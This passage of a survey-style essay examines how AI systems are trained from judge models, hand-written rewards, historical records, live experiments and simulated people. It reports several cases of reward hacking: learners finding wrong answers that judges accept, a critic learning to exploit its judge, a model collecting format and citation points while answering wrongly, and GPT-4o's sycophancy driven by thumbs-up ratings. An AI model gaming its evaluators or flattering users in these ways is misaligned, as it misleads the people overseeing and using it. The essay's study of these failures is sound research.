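Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge shown an answer scores how plausible it looks. In Zhou's experiment, which limited the models' reasoning, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors that training had produced. Judges built by different companies can evidently share a weakness, so a vote among them does not guarantee a correct verdict.

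Developers also can't tell from a judge's test score how well it will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of short stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on a fixed set of human stories, but judges trained to answer directly produced the better story-writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons. One model trained by a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and ended at 501. The ratings came from a larger learned judge, so they don't measure what readers would think, and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Still, the result is what one would expect if training rewards a model for finding its judge's mistakes, much as it rewarded the program that attacked KataGo.

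Over-optimisation can occur without a fall in overall quality. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. Developers who tracked only the success rate would not notice that this failure was increasing.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The main reply to the ceiling argument is that people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. Someone who can't factor 8,633 can still check a proposed answer by multiplying 89 by 97.

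Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured how much a learner can improve this way. The judge, a small Google model, could itself solve 66.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems. The learner, a more capable model, started slightly below that level. The table shows the learner's highest accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Learner's peak accuracy |
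|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Even without the critic, the learner scored about six points higher than its judge, so the judge's skill at the task didn't limit the learner's. Some of the gain may have come from ability that the more capable model already had, as with the students that outdid their supervisors. But with the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, because the learner found wrong answers that the judge would accept. On a task with no known answers, developers wouldn't be able to tell when to stop training.

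The critic was the same model in a second role. It argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge then voted eight times. For example, if six votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This setup kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, but it worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so it had learned to exploit the judge as well.

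Work is easiest to judge when it contains everything the rater needs. A reader can check a short proof line by line, and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. Longer work is harder to judge, since a large program may pass every test and still have a security hole. Even an easy check only helps if the rater does it. Wang's judge accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28, which is 41.

The reply fails for long-range plans. A manager rating a ten-year plan for entering a new market must predict how customers and competitors will respond, which takes most of the skill needed to write the plan. As Silver and Sutton note, a step towards a distant goal may do harm in the short term. A plan that loses money for three years before paying off will look worse to her than a safer one, unless she can see why the losses are worth it.

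### Helping raters with debate

An explanation might help evaluators see what they would otherwise miss. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI systems could provide such explanations to people judging unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Their experiments included 507 people. In the main one, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

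Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one side, sometimes the wrong one, made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These scores are modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The improvement still matters because debate corrected some false beliefs that people shared, which averaging can't do. But the truth about these topics was already known, so the honest side could cite good evidence, which doesn't exist for a strategy that nobody has tried.

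Debate had mixed results when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Developers who replace human raters with a weaker model can't assume that debate will make up for the model's weaknesses.

### Hand-written rewards

Hand-written reward functions are also human judgements about what good behaviour looks like, made before the learner has done anything. Engineers write them because the learner often succeeds too rarely to learn from success alone, as in NetHack. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, they might add points for moving the hand towards the handle. Such points are heuristics and can mislead. For example, points for walking like a person might keep a robot from discovering a faster gait unlike human walking.

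*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that earned points for correct answers and also for searching, citing sources and using the right format. It could earn the points for these easier behaviours even when its answer was wrong. The behavioural score and the accuracy rose together early in training, but they diverged at step 1302 and did not converge again.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, offer a way to use a heuristic reward without being stuck with its mistakes. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies at once. One, π_H, learns from the heuristic reward alone. The other, π, learns from both rewards and has to do at least as well as π_H on the real task:

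maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H),

where J is the total task reward, such as the distance a robot has walked, and H is the total heuristic reward.

The program enforces the condition by changing the weight of the task reward. At each step, π earns

(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward,

where α is never negative. If π is doing worse than π_H on the real task, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If π is ahead, α falls. The heuristic always counts for something, but it matters less whenever following it seems to be costing the robot real performance. Both policies learn from the same pool of attempts, half of them made by each.

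Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks for which experts had carefully designed heuristic rewards. On average, a policy trained with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic alone. Policies trained only on the task reward generally did worse than those trained on the heuristic, so the heuristic was useful. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight worked slightly worse than using the heuristic alone.

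HEPO helped more when the hand-written reward was poor. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward for the cabinet task in a short time. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the result of training on the experts' reward, ordinary training on the students' rewards scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94. HEPO did clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards. Two of the twelve rewards contained a sign error that gave the robot points for moving away from the cabinet.

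HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best possible policy, and it requires measuring J throughout training. The simulator makes this easy in these tasks because it records whether the cabinet is open. For the ten-year plan, J would be the result after ten years. The manager's rating would be available much sooner and could be used as J instead, but then the condition would only stop the heuristic from lowering her rating.

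## Objective outcomes without a simulator

A manager who can't wait ten years for the result of her own plan may have records of how other companies' plans turned out. The profits and bankruptcies in those records are objective signals. Next-word prediction, medicine, biology and weather forecasting show that such signals can be plentiful without a simulator. But it is much easier to learn from records what will happen than what to do.

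### Predictions that beat experts and simulators

Google's first model for retinal photographs learned from doctors' grades. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin, Avinash Varadarajan and colleagues at Google instead trained a network on facts about the patients, such as their age and sex, using photographs from about 284,000 people. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could identify which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors can't do this, and hadn't known there was a difference. If Google had asked doctors to label the photographs by sex, the labels would have been little better than chance, and a model could have learned almost nothing from them.

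The task has no medical use, since the patient's file already gives their sex. Accuracy can also drop on photographs from a new source. A similar model trained by Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) was 87% accurate on photographs from the collection it had learned from, but 79% on photographs from elsewhere. Poplin's team had a more modest result on a question that matters to doctors. Their model predicted heart attacks and other serious cardiac events over five years about as well as a standard risk score.

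A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. Physics determines the shape, but simulating the folding atom by atom is too slow for most proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned instead from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory and put in a public database. For each new protein, it also compares related proteins from other species. If two parts of the chain touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so paired mutations are a clue to which parts are close together.

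In 2020 the organisers of a biennial contest asked entrants to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant. AlphaFold 2 is less informative about how proteins move, partly because its training database contains mostly static structures.

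Weather agencies have spent decades improving simulators that solve the equations of the atmosphere, but models trained on records of past weather have overtaken them. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a network that DeepMind trained on 39 years of these records. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. Training penalises the difference between its prediction and the recorded state. For a ten-day forecast, the network takes 40 such steps, feeding its predictions back in as inputs. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

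Agencies now use machine-learning weather models every day. The European Centre put its own into operation in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures. In December 2025, the US weather service introduced a version of GraphCast that needs about 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than that equivalent at long range, but initially predicted their intensity worse.

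Physics-based simulators still contribute a good deal. The "past weather" GraphCast learned from is a reconstruction in which a physics model fills the gaps between observations, and a similar process produces the starting point for each forecast. Aardvark Weather (Anna Allen, Stratis Markou and colleagues, 2025) forecasts directly from observations, but it also learned partly from the reconstruction.

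Records also contain few examples of rare events. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the European Centre's physics model beat GraphCast and other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could use what it had learned from those in other regions. The equations of physics apply even to a storm that nobody has seen before, so a simulator built on them has an advantage in forecasting one.

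### What the records leave out

A forecast doesn't change the weather, so one record of the weather can be used to score any number of forecasts. But the record of a decision shows only what followed the action someone took. If a patient had surgery, her record doesn't show how she would have done on medication.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Suppose doctors chose between two drugs 20 times for each patient, tossing a coin each time. The simplest way to evaluate a fixed plan of 20 choices is to average the results of the patients who received exactly that sequence. The chance that a patient did is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A database of a million patients would contain about one match on average, with a 39% chance of containing none. Finding 100 matches would take about 105 million patients.

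The general method, *importance sampling*, gives each record a weight:

estimated value = average of w × R, where w = Π π(a | s) / μ(a | s).

R is the patient's result, π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation s, and μ(a | s) is the probability that the old policy did. The symbol Π means multiplying the ratios π(a | s)/μ(a | s) over all 20 steps. With the coin-tossing doctors, a matching record has a weight of about a million and every other record has a weight of zero. The estimate is right on average, but the chance result of a single patient can determine it.

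The problem is much smaller for plans that resemble past practice. If doctors made the planned choice 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, about 12% of patients (0.9²⁰) would match the whole plan. Records are therefore most informative about policies close to what people already do, but a far better policy might be quite different.

The number of decisions matters just as much. For a single choice between two options, half of the records match the rule being tested. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues compared rules for choosing news stories, using 33 million records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen stories at random for some visitors. Their rule, which considered the visitor's interests, earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard rule that didn't.

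For longer plans, a learner can combine parts of different patients' records. It estimates each drug's effect in each situation from all the patients who received it in that situation, then links the estimates into a sequence. This uses far more of the data, but it amounts to building a simulator from records, and errors in such simulators compound. It also works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the result.

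### Why doctors' choices distort the data

Medical records often fail that last condition. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to admit asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below average. A hospital that followed the model would have sent these high-risk patients home. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. The patient's condition affected both the treatment and the chance of survival, so the records mix the effect of the condition with the effect of the treatment.

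The *selective labels* problem arises when past decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. Suppose doctors test 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain for a blocked artery, and 20 of the tests are positive. A model trained on those results would learn a risk of about 20%. But the doctors may have chosen patients who looked pale, which the files don't mention. The risk among the other 900 could be much lower, but the test results don't show by how much. Manheim's example of a tumour that no radiologist can see presents the same difficulty.

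Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer partly overcame the problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a heart attack, then used later medical records to see what happened to patients doctors hadn't tested. Many patients the model rated as high risk were not tested and later suffered serious heart problems or died. Doctors also tested many patients at predictably low risk.

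The untested patients might still have differed in ways the files didn't show, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that some hospital shifts test more patients than others. Patients don't usually choose which shift they arrive on, so comparing shifts is close to a random experiment. More testing reduced deaths, but only among patients the model rated high-risk. This is good evidence that a model trained on outcomes can find errors that many doctors share, which a model trained on their opinions would have copied. However, the study covered only one decision, and it depended on near-random variation that the researchers were lucky to have.

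### The sepsis dispute

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires a series of decisions. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues (2018) claimed in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* that reinforcement learning could find better treatments in hospital records. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours, their policy chose among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. They estimated that the policy was better than the doctors' decisions, and in a second set of hospital records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

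The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Patients who got far more of a drug than usual were often the sickest, and some of what made them sick may be missing from the records. Even a policy that recommended a typical dose for everyone could then seem to save lives, because the patients furthest above its recommendation would die more often. The estimate of the policy's value has the same problem as the 20-step plan, and Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2019) warned that evaluations like this can depend on very few patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the doses the policy would have given individual patients and disputed that it had learned optimal treatment.

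Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) later studied a narrower decision, when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. They learned a rule that would have started it in 87% of patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment followed the rule had about a fifth lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences. Many more records are relevant when there is only one decision to learn, but confounding could still explain the lower odds of death, and a randomised trial would provide much stronger evidence.

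### When history is as good as a simulator

The missing outcomes are no obstacle if we can calculate them. A baker can work out what he would have earned by baking more bread, whereas a doctor can't work out how a patient would have responded to another drug. Suppose a loaf costs the baker 1 to make, sells for 3 and is worthless the next day, and customers wanted 7, 3 and 9 loaves on three days. Baking 5 loaves a day would have earned him 24 over the three days, and baking 8 would have earned him 30. He can score any number of other policies on the same three days.

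This works because the number of loaves he bakes doesn't change the number people want. The only uncertain part of the problem is demand, which the record contains, so the rest is arithmetic. Every recorded day can be used to evaluate every policy, whereas only one record in a million could be used to evaluate the 20-step plan.

The baker could still pick a policy that was merely lucky on the recorded days. If the days are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimated average daily profit for every one of N policies is at most

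range of daily profit × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of days. With a million policies, 10,000 days and δ = 0.05, the largest error is about 3% of the range. With 1,000 days it is about 9%. Tesauro was right that a fixed amount of history limits what a program can learn, but in problems like this one a moderate amount is enough to compare an enormous number of policies.

Amazon has used this method to decide how much stock to buy. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Dhruv Madeka, Kari Torkkola and colleagues, describes a policy trained by replaying past demand, prices and delivery delays. The policy's orders changed the simulated stock but not the replayed history, so it could learn without a simulation of how millions of shoppers behave. In a live test, it held about 12% less stock than the existing system without a significant loss of revenue.

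The assumption fails when a different action would have changed the rest of the record. A customer who finds the shelf empty may not come back, and a very large order may slow a supplier down. A small investor can replay old share prices, but a fund that buys a tenth of a company will push the price up. A negotiator's opening offer affects what the other side says next, so old transcripts can't show how the other side would have answered a different offer.

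Records can also be incomplete even when the assumption holds. If the baker bakes 5 loaves and sells them all, his till records 5 sales but not the customers who left without a loaf, so he has to estimate how many there were.

### Learning from live experiments

A company can get the missing outcomes by trying the alternatives on real people. In an A/B test, it shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, confounding is not a problem.

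Such tests regularly contradict expert opinion. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a small change to Bing's ad headlines that a Microsoft employee suggested. Managers gave it a low priority, and it went untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The article also reports that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing produce positive results, so the experts who propose changes are usually wrong about whether they will help.

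The cost depends on how small an effect one wants to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in the share of people who buy, each version needs roughly

16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

people, where p is the usual share. If 5% of visitors buy and the new version raises this to 5.25%, the test needs about 122,000 people per version. A large website can have that many visitors in a day. A hospital that performs 500 heart operations a year would need nearly five centuries to detect a change of the same size in its death rate.

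A program can run such experiments continuously and train on the results. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), from the makers of the programming tool Cursor, describes a model that suggests code as programmers type. In the simplest version of its reward, the model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if she rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If she accepts with probability p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

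0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day and could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This is a strong counterexample to Lee's claim that learning from real outcomes is slow and laborious. Cursor managed without a simulator of programmers. However, each suggestion is a single small action, programmers respond in seconds, and a bad suggestion does almost no harm. A program that negotiates mergers would have none of these advantages.

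Experiments on people also have ethical limits. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether more positive or negative posts would change the mood of what they wrote. The effect was tiny, but the results caused an outcry when they were published in 2014, because the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. Patients in medical trials normally have to give consent, and doctors can't randomly assign a treatment they have good reason to think is worse. Learning a policy by trial and error requires trying actions that look bad, which are the hardest to justify testing on people.

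### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton propose training on outcomes like these, on a much larger scale, instead of on expert ratings. They call a signal that comes from the agent's environment a *grounded reward*. They expect agents connected to the world to have plenty of these signals, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, hunger and "likes". A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and an agent working on global warming from carbon dioxide measurements.

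Because no single measurement captures what a user wants, they propose learning at two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a combination of measurements. At the upper level, a neural network adjusts the combination to keep the user satisfied. For example, someone who asks to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If she complains of exhaustion, the network can give more weight to sleep. A few comments from her could guide a great deal of learning from the measurements.

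One objection is that agents can game the measurements. An agent could lower a user's resting heart rate by recommending a drug that slows the heart, without making her any fitter. "Likes" are especially easy to game. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a probable cause. A user who likes health advice before trying it is also prejudging it, much as an expert would.

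They accept that people game goals too, and reply that the upper level can correct a bad reward as users notice its effects. This works when the harm shows up quickly. A user can report exhaustion within days, but she won't notice for years that her diet is damaging her arteries, and until then the agent learns from her satisfaction with the diet.

A second objection is that important outcomes arrive too slowly. Suppose a language-teaching program is testing whether a new method raises exam scores by one point, where scores typically vary by 15. By the same kind of calculation, it needs about 3,600 students for each method. If the exam comes at the end of a six-month course, the program can run only two such comparisons in sequence each year. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played millions of games in three days. Silver and Sutton note that new drugs will still need trials that can't finish overnight,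 though they present this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow an AI system's self-improvement.

These objections reinforce each other, because the obvious way to reduce delay is to use a faster measurement, which may be easier to game. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The heartbeat readings were objective and quick to collect, and a learner rewarded for improving them would have prescribed the drugs.

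Silver now has the money to test his ideas. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The UK's state-owned British Business Bank contributed $20 million. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six senior people. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and another had helped to build Google's weather models. The company still had no product (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*).

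The little that is public about Ineffable Intelligence's methods suggests a return to simulators. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia invested in the company, write that its system will use no human data and will learn "in a world built to teach it". Constantin likewise describes agents that learn inside simulated worlds. Agents could practise quickly and cheaply in such a world, which is often impossible with real outcomes. But the rewards would not come from the real world, as the essay's main argument requires, and the skills learned would still have to carry over. The essay does make an exception, allowing a search for stronger materials to take its reward from a materials simulator.

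Sutton has taken a different route, founding Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience and correct what they have learned as they act. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Agents trained on their own experience will learn about slow outcomes only as fast as those outcomes arrive.

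## How accurately machines can simulate people

An accurate simulator of people would remove that wait. A program could try a thousand sales pitches on simulated customers in the time it takes to try one on a real customer. According to premise 3, nobody has such a simulator. Since 2024, several teams have tried to build one and compared the results with real people, so the simulators' errors can now be measured.

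People are much harder to simulate than Go. Go has a short set of rules, and the whole position is visible on the board. Human behaviour follows no short set of laws, and it depends on beliefs and memories that others can't observe and that people may not report accurately. People also react to one another, so a small error can spread. If simulated shoppers are slightly too calm about a rumoured shortage, the simulation may miss the panic buying. And people may change their behaviour once they learn of a prediction. When a navigation app tells drivers that a road will be clear, so many may take it that it becomes blocked.

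### What a simulator has to get right

"Accurate" can mean several things. Suppose a streaming service has only ever charged between £8 and £10 a month. *Next-choice prediction* means predicting whether a customer will renew this month, given everything she has done so far. *Realistic generation* means producing a believable year of behaviour for an invented customer, without a real customer's choices to correct the simulation along the way. *What-if accuracy* means correctly predicting how customers would respond to something nobody has tried, such as charging £15.

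A program can do well at one of these and badly at the others. For example, a program that assumes each customer will do what she did last month predicts renewals very well, but its simulated customers never cancel, and its predictions are the same whether the price is £8 or £15.

Training a policy requires what-if accuracy, because the aim is to find actions that people haven't thought of. The simulation lemma only guarantees a good result if the simulator is right in every situation the policy might reach, but records of past behaviour are least informative about actions that nobody has taken. Realistic generation isn't enough, though it helps because a simulated customer has to respond sensibly throughout a conversation.

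### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict people's choices across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024) and published it in Nature the following year. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote it as text. They then used imitation learning, with the usual cross-entropy loss, to fine-tune Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what each person chose.

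Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on those participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that Centaur gave the choice each person made a probability of roughly 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments it hadn't trained on, including one with logic questions from a law school admission test.

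Each prediction started from the person's real choices up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue that this can hide a serious weakness, using a reversal task as an example. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap without warning halfway through. Suppose she picks option 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change, and picks option 2 for the other 45. A program that always predicts "same as last time" gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first one right. It misses only the switch, which is what the experiment is about. If the program plays the game itself, it picks one option and repeats it for all 100 rounds.

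When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play, feeding its own choices back to it, it responded weakly to the swap. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. Llama without the fine-tuning was worse at predicting choices but switched more realistically. They compared the models' play in this task with that of a simple learning model rather than real people, so the result is weaker than it looks. But they did have human data for a card-sorting test, in which players have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which hadn't trained on this test, made many more errors than people did.

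The two teams disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of choices left. They compared different statistics, so both findings may be right. Even then, a learner could exploit Centaur during training wherever it didn't behave like a person.

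Centaur also works only with written versions of experiments. Its training data include a written version of a task in which people normally press a key at one signal and hold back at another. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) suggests giving people the same text that Centaur received, which would show whether the written task measures the same behaviour as the original.

### Copies of real people

Other teams have tried to simulate particular individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model information about one person at a time and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice,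 two weeks apart.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants | 75.2% |
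| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulating people from their demographics was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. A simulator can exceed that rate. For example, someone who answers "yes" four times out of five agrees with herself 68% of the time, but a simulator that always answers "yes" agrees with her 80% of the time.

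Researchers often report a simulator's accuracy as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers, which can make the simulator look better than it is. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier figure of 85% for simulations built from two-hour interviews. In Park and colleagues' current data, giving everyone the most common answer to each question would score 75% on that measure.

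The interviews were less useful for predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games for real stakes, including one where they decided how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics were wrong by 0.27 on average, and simulations based on the interview and survey answers were wrong by 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was wrong by 0.28. People's own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks, so more accurate predictions were possible. The simulated players' choices tended to be too close to whichever choice earned the most.

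Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both the people and their simulations. This is closer to a test of what-if accuracy, because the simulations had to respond to a change in the situation. The simulations ranked the experiments well by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. But with only five experiments, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.99 for the true correlation. The typical simulated effect was also 4.9 times too large. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who trusted such an estimate would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

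Peng and colleagues tested simulated individuals, or "digital twins", on less familiar questions. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. In early tests, twins built from the dataset predicted people's answers correctly about 72% of the time, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. With partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 74.8%. Twins given only a person's demographics scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%.

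The full twins were somewhat better at ranking people correctly, but their average correlation with the real answers was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were too similar to one another on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were more accurate for people with more education and income.

Park and colleagues' more encouraging results may be partly due to the questions they used. They removed questions that the interview had asked directly, but they estimated that the transcripts still contained the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and enough information to infer the answers to about another 40%. A two-hour conversation about someone's life is less likely to reveal how they would respond to an unfamiliar product. The studies also used different language models, although newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve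 Peng and colleagues' results.

Peng and colleagues tested the twins for the default effect, which is people's tendency to keep whichever option someone has already selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. The researchers think this is probably because the language model had learned about the classic experiment from its training text. If so, success on famous experiments is poor evidence that a simulator can predict the results of new ones.

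Group averages are easier to predict because individual errors partly cancel, but shared errors remain. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They estimate this is about as accurate as asking ten people. A simulator can do better on familiar kinds of question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that predicted the distribution of answers to new questions from familiar surveys. On average, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match its predictions, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On opinion surveys, it also got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model.

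Accuracy of this kind can be enough for screening ideas. Suppose a company has 100 ideas for an advert and can afford to test ten. If the simulated and real effects have a correlation of 0.5, and both are normally distributed, the ten ideas with the highest simulated effects will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations better than ten chosen at random. It doesn't matter if the simulator makes every effect five times too large, because the company will measure the real effects before spending much money. A learner that trains entirely on simulated people has no real measurements to correct such errors.

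### Simulated customers

Developers already use simulated people to test and train AI assistants. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants, a language model plays someone who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

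The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues combined these and other comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Giving one model instructions based on these findings made some of its habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The people were playing a role too, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

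*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer could move an assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study also compared simulated customers with Americans on tasks of six levels of difficulty, and the success rates differed by 15 points on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers assigned the levels using only five simulated attempts at each task, and a task may have failed all five times by chance. The average gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated customers represented some people much worse than others. Chance in assigning the levels is less likely to explain this difference between groups.

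Even an unrealistic simulated customer could be useful for training if the assistant's skills carry over to real customers, and there is some evidence that they can. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that tests with real people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a system that trains assistants on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. In that work, a program that practised with an imitation of human players later cooperated with real people, whereas programs that practise only with one another can develop conventions that people don't understand.

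In both cases the person wants the program to succeed, and so has a reason to make up for its mistakes, unlike a buyer in a negotiation. Many other results don't involve real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes assistants that trained on a simulator learned from data instead of on GPT-5.5. Their average score across nine new users rose from 26.1 to 29.5, but all nine were models too. They may share unrealistic habits, just as judges from different companies can share a weakness.

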